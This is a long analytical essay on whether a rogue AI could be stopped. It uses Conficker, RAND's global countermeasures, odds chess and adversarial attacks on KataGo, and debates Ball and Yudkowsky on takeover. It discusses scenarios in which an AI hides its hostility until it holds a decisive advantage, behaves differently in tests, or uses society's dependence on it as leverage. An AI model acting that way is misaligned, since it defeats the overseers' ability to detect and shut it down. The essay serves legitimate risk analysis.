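Some countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better. Infections did not decline at a significantly different rate there (p = 0.54), though with only seven such countries the test could have missed a modest effect. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a Dutch assessment covering several botnets, reports lower infection rates in countries with long-established programmes, but in its ranking for Conficker alone, countries with no programme did about as well. Providers within a country sometimes differed more from each other than countries did.

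By 2019, the estimate was as many as 500,000 infected machines. If the number had kept falling by 37% a year from a million in 2014, only about 110,000 would have been left, so either the decline slowed or the two counts are not comparable. Asghari had already said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the owners who had still not cleaned their machines "might remain infected forever".

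### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, far more than wars did. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared it eradicated. The virus had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and a single vaccination protected people for years, so health workers could trace each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

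How much harm a thing does and how hard it is to get rid of are separate questions, and all the combinations occur. Conficker has been harder to eliminate than smallpox, but smallpox was clearly more powerful. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and has outlasted a worldwide eradication campaign.

The two do influence each other, though, through the people who decide how hard to try. Governments paid for the smallpox campaign because smallpox was terrible. Internet providers had to pay staff to contact customers about Conficker, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that some did not bother because the working group had already made the botnet harmless. They think this was a mistake, since a machine with one infection is often open to others. About 15% of the internet addresses that they saw in a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker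 logs. (The figure falls to 6% if one compares the lists day by day, which reduces the errors from changing addresses.)

People may not make the effort to stop a serious threat, because they respond to the harm they can see. Most of the time, a machine infected with Conficker gave its owner little reason to suspect anything. An AI system with harmful aims might also do nothing alarming until it was widespread.

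### Three senses of "cannot be stopped"

When people say that something cannot be stopped, they may mean that no available action would stop it, as with an earthquake. They may also mean that some action would stop it, but nobody will accept the consequences. Governments could end road deaths by banning cars, for example, but none will. A third possible meaning is that the people who would have to act will not coordinate. A fish stock would recover if every fleet stayed in port, but each fleet does better by going out while the others stay in.

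This report calls something unstoppable only if no available action would stop it. In the other two cases, humanity could stop the thing by acting together but does not.

It can be hard to tell a prohibitive cost from a failure to coordinate, because people often give high cost as their reason for refusing to cooperate. One test is to imagine that a single person owned everything affected and bore all the costs. If that person would act, the obstacle is coordination; otherwise, it is cost.

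The means to fight Conficker existed, and the main obstacle was coordinating their use. The update kept the worm out of a machine, and in January 2009 Microsoft released a free tool that removed the early versions. A single owner of all the infected machines would very probably have cleaned most of them, if only because infected machines attracted other infections. But the machines belonged to millions of people, many of whom did not know they had the worm. Some ran pirated copies of Windows and avoided updates for fear that their copies would stop working. Providers could have contacted these people, but each provider would have paid for work that mostly benefited strangers.

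The working group's success supports this reading. Three companies ran the five main domains on the original list, so their agreement achieved much of the blocking. Even the longer list needed only about a hundred registries, and ICANN could find someone to call at each, whereas nobody could call the owners of five million infected computers. In the language of effectivity functions, a small group could guarantee that an address was blocked, but guaranteeing an internet free of the worm would have taken nearly everybody.

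Security researchers could also have released a program that disabled the worm on other people's machines without the owners' cooperation. Rodney Joffe, who came to lead the working group, wrote that laws against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had prevented this. Legislators could have made an exception, but that would have let outsiders alter private computers, including some that ran medical equipment. Many people would find that unacceptable even to get rid of a more dangerous worm.

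Coordination is also hard to sustain. The working group never settled when its job would be finished. Its members told the Rendon Group about burnout, and some national registries said they would stop blocking addresses for the later version. One interviewee thought another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. Law enforcement has since become more involved in such efforts. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice announced an operation against the Sality botnet with actions in four countries, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. One of the operation's two private partners, the Shadowserver Foundation, had also belonged to the Conficker group.

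### Stopping a rogue AI

The same three senses apply to AI. If a system runs only in one company's data centre, and the company is willing to turn it off, it is not yet unstoppable in any of these senses. A system that has copied itself to computers around the world is a harder case.

Conficker survived in this way without any intelligence, so it is an imperfect guide to what an intelligent program could do. People wrote each new version in response to what the defenders did, and the worm stopped changing when those people stopped writing. An AI system might write its own new versions, and might leave defenders less time than the weeks that the working group had. Several of the group's members said that if analysing the worm's code had taken six months, it would have been far too late.

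In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined what a government could do in such a case. Vermeer defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for an event in which AI operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. The study covers only the extreme case of a system that has spread or will probably spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and it assumes that such a system might be able to keep going without human maintenance. Vermeer chose three responses that might have global reach and the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

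The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only a small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how well this would work, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably and data centres may weaken it more. The likely harm is far clearer. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

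A government might instead try to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic, disrupting the one that translates names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. The internet has few central points of failure. Many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States, there are more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 cables in service or planned, and private connections bypass many of them. Attacking the name system looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But names exist for people's convenience, and an AI could probably use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI,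 and people would then have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to organise the search.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply across the world's computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the system and delete them. Neither exists. The vermin would clog machines that people rely on, and the rogue AI might find and use any off switch their makers built in. The constraints needed to keep a hunter under human control might prevent it from winning, but without them it might become a second rogue. A hunter could, however, use whole data centres, while its opponent might have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

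The study concludes that existing tools may well be ineffective against an AI that has spread worldwide. It also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before such a crisis and, above all, prevent it.

The study does not show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable in the strict sense. It objects to high-altitude detonations mostly because they would do too much damage, though they also might not work. An internet shutdown would be damaging too, but Vermeer's main objection is that no single country controls enough of the network, so countries would have to coordinate. AI tools are the only option for which the main question is whether any available action would succeed, and the answer is unknown. The study also considers only what one government could do suddenly and alone. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would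 probably be critical to an overall strategy, and it says that advance planning could make other responses possible. Many countries with an agreed plan might be able to do what the United States cannot do by itself in a few days.

They might not agree in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One central need was to establish who or what was responsible, since this would shape how other countries responded. The Conficker group could start blocking addresses without knowing who had written the worm, but a government that asks a rival to turn off its data centres will probably first have to prove that neither it nor another state is behind the attack.

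### Dependence

Shutting down the internet would do great harm because people use it for so much. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things a shutdown would disrupt. The internet has no aims and does nothing to defend itself, but even if it had a single off switch, hardly anyone would be willing to keep the internet off for long.

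Society could come to depend on an AI system in the same way. Suppose that hospitals use it to plan treatment, grid operators use it to balance supply and demand, and banks use it to approve payments. Each may have good reason to adopt it. But as the people who used to do this work retire or fall out of practice, turning the system off would do more and more harm, even if the system itself never changes. Its developers could have a switch that works perfectly and good evidence that something is wrong, and still find that turning the system off would kill more people than leaving it on.

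Such a system would be hard to stop because of the cost, but this alone would not let it decide what people do. If the system, or whoever controlled it, could threaten to withhold its services, that threat would provide the kind of leverage Wang describes.

One could object that people depend on the service, not the particular system that provides it. If one AI model misbehaves, a hospital can switch to a competitor's model or an older version. This is a good objection if a substitute exists, works with the same equipment and does not share the fault. It is weaker if most available models come from a few developers who train them in similar ways.

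The cost of a shutdown also depends on choices people make beforehand. Vermeer warns of massive economic harm if the internet is shut down without preparation or efforts to build resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national AI strategy as companies and governments integrate AI agents into economic, technical and social systems. For a hospital, this might mean keeping enough trained staff to work without the system and occasionally turning it off for a day to check that they can. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to give them up.

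## Chess and Go engines that beat every human

Vermeer asked which tools a government could use against a rogue AI. Some writers think the choice of tools hardly matters, because a superintelligence outperforms humans at everything. They argue that stopping one would be a contest of planning, deception and invention, which humans would lose because they are worse at all three. If this argument works, any superintelligent system is unstoppable by definition.

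### The argument from definition

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 forum post, gives a very short version of the argument. It traces "intelligence" to Latin words meaning "choose between" and defines it as whatever allows someone to choose what happens, even against active opposition. It concludes that anyone who builds a machine more intelligent than all humans has given up control to it, with "no extra argument steps necessary". The machine would only have to make decisions slightly more reliably than any combination of humans who opposed it, which would not require magic powers or new physics.

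The post supports this last claim with figures for Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has a little over 2,000. The post estimates that each 1,500 points a player gains triple the odds that their team wins. A top player is about eight times that far above the average, so the odds are 3⁸ (6,561) to 1. But that advantage is enormous. An advantage of 1,500 points gives odds of only 3 to 1, and a slight advantage gives less than that. The post argues that small advantages compound. They can when the winner of one round keeps the gains for the next, as in business or war, but each game of Dota 2 starts afresh.

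The definition itself causes more trouble. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, discusses a trick with definitions in its reply to the critic Maciej Cegłowski. "A implies B" and "B implies C" may both look obvious while "B" means something different in each, so that A does not imply C at all. MIRI knows of no case in which Bostrom makes this mistake, but the forum post seems to make it. AI companies are trying to build systems that are more intelligent than humans in the sense of doing better at cognitive tasks. The post shows only that a system would prevail over humans if it were more intelligent in the sense of being able to prevail over them. (Dean Ball has made a similar charge of tautology.)

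Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have complained that this kind of reasoning defeats every proposed countermeasure in advance. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson called the off switch the most basic idea for keeping a powerful AI safe. People usually answer that a superintelligence would have thought of the switch too. They can say the same about a sealed room or a second AI guarding the first, without ever looking at how these measures work. Aaronson also said that he had stayed away from the subject for years. Even if humans would be as powerless as chimpanzees, he could not see what anyone wanted him to do about it.

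An argument can be completely general and still be valid, and someone who makes this point can also accept that a sealed room is better than no room. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out every perpetual-motion machine in advance, so a physicist doesn't need to study the gears. But physicists have a great deal of independent evidence that energy is conserved. The claim that the more capable side wins whatever the circumstances also needs evidence. Chess provides some, because engines have been far better than any human for years.

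### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Gap in rating (D) | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | 1 point in 11 games |
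| 800 | 0.990 | 1 point in 101 games |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 1 point in 10,001 games |

Each further 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. Tripling the odds takes only about 190 points in chess, compared with 1,500 in the forum post's version of Dota 2. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2,833 in January 2025, when the best engines were above 3,600. He would score a little more than one point in a hundred games against them, according to the formula. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur player titotal estimated a personal rating of about 1,100, against 3,549 for the engine Stockfish. That gap works out at about one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thought the true figure was probably lower.

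The expected score never reaches 1, however large the rating gap, so a rating cannot show that a player is certain to win. Chess may not even have a strategy that guarantees a win. It has no hidden or simultaneous moves, so either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Nobody has proved which is true, but the Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, from December 2026, notes that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws. Most games between correspondence players, who may consult engines, also end in draws.

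If perfect play leads to a draw, some strategy would let a human draw every game against Stockfish. But no human can find or follow this strategy. Effectivity functions count a strategy whether or not the player could discover it. When people ask what humanity can guarantee against an AI, they should count only strategies that humans could find and follow. By that standard, humans cannot guarantee even a draw against Stockfish when both sides start with the same pieces.

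### Playing without a knight

Chess players of unequal skill often make a game fairer by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine.

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, the computer world champion of 2019. Komodo started each game without a knight, and each player had fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move. Smerdon won five and lost one, as Doggers reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. Until then, no grandmaster on record had accepted a knight from any opponent in a formal match at that pace.

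In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon put the rating gap at 900 points, enough for Komodo to score more than 99 out of 100 in ordinary games. Three-quarters of respondents to a survey before the match expected Komodo to win easily. Smerdon lost the first game after a blunder that immediately gave back his extra piece. He then tried to simplify the position instead of looking for the objectively strongest moves. He exchanged pieces whenever he could, sometimes giving up a pawn to do so. When few pieces remain, an extra one counts for more and the engine has fewer chances to set traps. On the second day he also chose an opening that blocks the centre with pawns.

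Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster on the Komodo team, concluded that a knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed. Four years later, this was no longer true. By then Kaufman had joined volunteers who were adapting another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds. In March 2024 they used one of Leela's ordinary networks, with a setting that made it expect weaker replies, and the grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3. They then trained a network for games that begin a knight down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network won fourteen games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had the same time limit as Smerdon.

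Stronger players then tried to beat Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results for Navara and Awonder Liang, and announces a slower match against Benjamin, who had advised IBM when its Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kaufman posted the result of that match in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and added that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, had just lost 8.5–0.5. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast-chess players, lost with an extra knight and then with an extra rook.

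| Date | Human player | What the engine gave up | Time for the human | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Smerdon | Knight (Komodo) | 15 min + 10 s a move | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
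| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | Rook, and the first move in eight of 14 games | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

Time seems to matter about as much as pieces. Liang, rated 2,687, won none of his ten games at three minutes, but Benjamin, rated more than 200 points lower, won his match with an hour on the clock. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, Benjamin won the first two games from blocked positions like those Smerdon had aimed for. He later protected his lead by taking draws in games where he was ahead. Leela spent only about a second on each move, so the longer time limit mainly helped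 the human.

The players in Jerusalem were weaker, ranging from good club players to two international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives their average rating as 2,166. They had an extra rook and an hour and a half each, and were offered prize money for wins and draws, but they won only five of 31 games. Everyone who won a game scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, while some who lost scored above 90%. The developers compared these games with fast ones against top grandmasters and estimated that the slower pace was worth about 600 rating points to a human. They think a player now needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even with an extra rook in a slow game, and about 2,600 with an extra knight.

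In March 2026, a $300 prize was offered to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 fast games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Xiong succeeded, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that he said it helped to have played many earlier games against a version without a queen. It also predicts that Leela would do noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

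A large enough advantage in pieces or time can make up for a large disadvantage in skill, but the advantage needed has changed quickly. Much of the change came from training engines specially for odds games. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would itself. If it starts a knight down, it evaluates every move as losing, and it may exchange pieces into an ending that any grandmaster can win. Sadler, an English grandmaster, explains that at odds, keeping the position tense, even if this means giving up more pawns, matters much more than finding the best move.

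More computing power can make an engine play worse at odds, when it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on how odds engines choose their moves, reports that an engine using the usual method and playing without a queen improved as it examined more positions, but only up to about 800 per move. Beyond that, it played more like engines that are strongest in even games and weaker at odds. The paper proposes a different method, which gained Leela about 150 points against humans online. A system's results in even contests may therefore understate what it could do from a weak position if trained to play from one.

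### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal used odds chess to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Nobody can say which moves will beat the amateur, but everybody knows who will win. titotal, the amateur with a rating of about 1,100, played Stockfish without its queen and won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed around 50 games to win one. Without a knight it won every time.

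This is a good answer to the claim that the better player always wins. It is a weaker guide to how large an advantage is enough, because Stockfish had no special training for odds. By the end of 2025, Leela's developers thought a human needed to be close to an international master to break even in fast games against their version that plays without a queen. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, another forum post, reports that its writer lost to that version almost every time.

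An advantage also helps less if people don't know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a strong club player, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Governments may likewise have far more soldiers and computers than a rogue AI but use them badly.

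Odds chess also makes the forum post's definition of intelligence look strange. If intelligence is the power to choose what happens despite opposition, Komodo became less intelligent when it played without a knight, and a general becomes more intelligent when reinforcements arrive. People can use the word this way, but then a system could surpass every human at every cognitive task and still not be more intelligent than they are, because it might lack the resources to overcome their opposition.

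### A strategy that beats KataGo

In odds chess the human gets something extra at the start. In Go, people have beaten superhuman programs without any such help.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a free program that learned by playing against copies of itself, and it is far stronger than any human professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

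The adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo because an untrained adversary would have lost every game to the finished program and learned little. They switched to a stronger version each time the adversary was winning often enough.

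The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. But once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often changes that estimate only one move before the capture. The original KataGo lost 97% of its games to this adversary, even with enough search to be much stronger than the best humans. It still lost 72% of a smaller set of games with so much search that each move would take more than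 an hour on good home equipment.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. An Elo rating gives each player one number, so it cannot represent a circle like this, and KataGo's rating did not reveal its weakness. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and still made a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid, contrary to the forum post's assumption that hard competition removes exploitable mistakes.

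People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea to beat several other leading Go programs.

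But humans found the weakness only with the help of an adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It also required a copy of KataGo that would play as many games as the researchers wanted without learning from them.

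### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began training it on positions with rings, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and beat all of them with newly trained adversaries. The first was the developer's own, which by then had been running for longer. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met but not the next one. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The resulting program played at a professional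 level but also lost to the ring attack.

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by the best adversary tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, without ring training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, without ring training | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, with ring training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more ring training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more ring training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

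With these defences, adversaries won less often than against the original program, especially when KataGo searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make the attack require too much computing to be practical. Still, one adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defence, beat the program produced by the arms race in 81% of games at 512 search steps. Since the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program may never face an opponent that would punish a particular mistake.

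Such mistakes should be easier to remove in Go than in most settings, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass. An AI system in the world would face a much wider range of attacks. This gives some hope to people who might have to stop one, but it also means that AI systems would be less reliable as guards over other AI systems.

### Conflicts without rules or rematches

Someone could accept all of these results and still object that a real conflict would differ from a match because it would have no fixed rules, no agreed handicap and no second game.

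The lack of rules outside chess probably favours the more intelligent side overall. titotal concedes that the real world has secrets, betrayals, new technologies and many more possible strategies than chess, and that all of these help whoever is better at thinking. A losing chess engine cannot invent a new piece or bribe the arbiter. But the rules of a match also protect the engine. Smerdon could not win by unplugging Komodo, whereas people fighting a rogue AI could cut off its electricity while it still depended on equipment they controlled.

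Nobody would set the odds in advance either. Humanity would start with armies, power stations and nearly all the world's computers, but nobody knows whether this is worth a pawn or several queens. An extra queen gives a player 30% more material, and titotal thinks 30% more people would be far too small an advantage, since generals have often beaten much larger armies. Humanity's advantage might also shrink before anyone noticed a threat. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a hostile superintelligence would stay hidden until it was sure of winning, by which time it might have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Humans would have to detect it before they could use their resources against it, and it might be better at hiding than they are at finding it.

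This is a serious objection to treating odds chess as a reason for confidence, but it does not support the argument from definition. If a conflict with an AI is so unlike chess that Smerdon's victory is irrelevant, then the amateur's certain defeat by a grandmaster is irrelevant too, and both Miles's and titotal's comparisons fail. Whether the AI would win depends on what it controls, how soon people notice, and how much they can do without its cooperation, none of which follows from the meaning of "superintelligence".

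The objection that humanity might not get a rematch after losing to a superintelligence is harder to answer. Smerdon lost his first game and Xiong lost on his first day, and both later won because they could learn and try again. The Go adversary lost many games before it won any. The AI might also have only one chance, since a failed attempt could lead people to shut down every copy.

Developers can look for weaknesses in their own system before a real conflict by attacking a copy in a closed test, where they can lose as often as they like. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo in much the same way. Any weakness the developers found might let them stop the system later, if it had not learned to correct that weakness by then. The system would also have to behave in tests as it would in a real conflict. KataGo had no reason to play differently against the adversary than against anyone else, but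 a system trying to avoid being stopped might hide how it would respond.

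## Dean Ball's argument from the limits of intelligence

Ball thinks an AI system that tried to take over the world would fail, partly because it would have to find out most of what it needed to know. A chess engine, by contrast, knows the rules and can see the whole board. He makes this argument in *2023*, an essay named for the year he formed his views on AI risk. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, so a more intelligent mind finds patterns that fit the same data better, or finds the same patterns sooner. By this standard, he expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years. He denies only that more intelligence would remove every other obstacle to getting things done.

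Ball writes that although Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him, he would beat Aristotle on a biology test. He then imagines Aristotle raising a baby in ancient Greece who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, or even 1,000. He doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles. People usually learn such facts by trying things out, through scientific experiments and new companies, which take time and often a lot of money.

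Other facts are already known to somebody, but an AI could not learn them just by reading. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what its staff know, and nobody has managed to write down some of the rest. No single employee knows it all, so it exists only in the way they work together. Ball takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people.

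Ball derives four obstacles to a takeover from all this. An AI would need capital. It would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict. It would have to discover things that people deliberately hide, and it would keep running into procedures in which humans check what is happening. He thinks no single obstacle would stop an AI, but that together they would defeat even one that wanted to take over and had no safeguards.

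An argument from a combination of obstacles depends on how likely the AI is to get past each one, and Ball gives no figures. If the AI had an independent 50% chance at each of the four, it would get past all of them about 6% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it would succeed about 66% of the time. But the chances are probably not independent. Money can buy expertise, and a system that can persuade engineers to share secrets can probably persuade inspectors too. The more strongly these abilities are correlated, the closer the overall chance comes to the chance of passing the hardest obstacle alone.

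### The falling apple

Ball argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. According to Ball, Yudkowsky has claimed that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple.

The claim comes from *That Alien Message*, a story that Yudkowsky published in 2008. In it, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker, one star each second. The flickers encode a 4,194,304-bit picture of another universe, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. The next picture starts ten years later. With that much time to think about each picture, people work out much of the other universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used the evidence available to him very poorly. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would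 invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

This is weaker than Ball's paraphrase, since a theory can be on a list of candidates without being known to be true. Yudkowsky also accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thinks this limit is far above anything humans achieve. Four million perfectly informative bits could identify one possibility in a set so large that its size takes more than a million digits to write. Real pictures contain much less information, because most of each frame repeats the one before.

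titotal, who played the odds games against Stockfish, is a computational physicist and has examined the apple claim in detail. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. (titotal's own figure for the movement is about ten times smaller.) A webcam would therefore show both apples falling straight down and ignoring each other. To a mind that had never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against Newton. The camera might just as well be in an accelerating spaceship.

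Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he had to set out to do it, with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. No amount of intelligence could have found relativity in them, because the programs that drew them did not contain it.

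titotal's objections succeed against the strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, and probably leave the weak one standing. But the weak one is not much use to an AI that wants to build something. As titotal points out, a real system would have far more to go on than three frames. Yudkowsky's story includes this too. When his characters finally get access to the aliens' internet, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. Even there, the superior minds rely on experiments that someone else has done.

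In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky made the other claim that Ball attacks. He compared humanity's conflict with a hostile superhuman AI to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". Some laboratories make proteins to order for customers who email them DNA sequences. Yudkowsky argued that an AI confined to the internet could use such a service to create artificial life, or go straight to molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule).

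Ball and Yudkowsky disagree largely about speed. Ball says he would support banning AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery overnight. Yudkowsky does not say in his article how long that step would take, but he expects everyone to die shortly after someone builds a powerful enough AI under present conditions.

### Three centuries of thought in a day

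In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply on Substack, alont agrees with Ball about Aristotle's pupil but thinks the comparison is bad, because a modern AI would start with much of humanity's written knowledge. It could also connect findings from more fields than one person has time to read. Google's method of ranking web pages, for example, came from noticing that links between pages work like citations between academic papers.

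alont proposes a different thought experiment. Put an alien mind, far more intelligent than any human, in a data centre with most of what people have written, and freeze the rest of the world. The mind makes 10,000 copies of itself, each of which thinks ten times as fast as a person. In one day they do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years. alont asks whether anyone could predict what the world would find when it unfroze.

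Freezing the world also stops every experiment in it. Ball could answer that 274 years of pure thought would be like those of Aristotle's pupil, except that they would start from a better library. Whether a better library is enough depends on the subject. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and an AI that writes a program can test it on its own computer. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* reports that an AI system proved a long-standing conjecture about quantum computers in November 2026, and that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites this work, along with an AI search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Freezing the world would hardly have slowed either project.

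The need to build and test things would slow down engineering much more. A discussion at Understanding AI, a newsletter, uses the example of a rocket. A million AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed could design one quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it, and there is much less room to speed that up. Ball wants to loosen this constraint. He has promoted automated laboratories that would run thousands of experiments at once, and says he has written them into public policy. They would help most when the experiments do not depend on one another's results. If each month-long experiment has to wait for the result of the last, a thousand laboratories are hardly faster than one.

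### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball's deepest argument is about prediction. He imagines a planet with mountains but no water, which will soon gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence gets a map of the planet and has to predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in fifty years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer before those rivers, lakes and oceans had formed.

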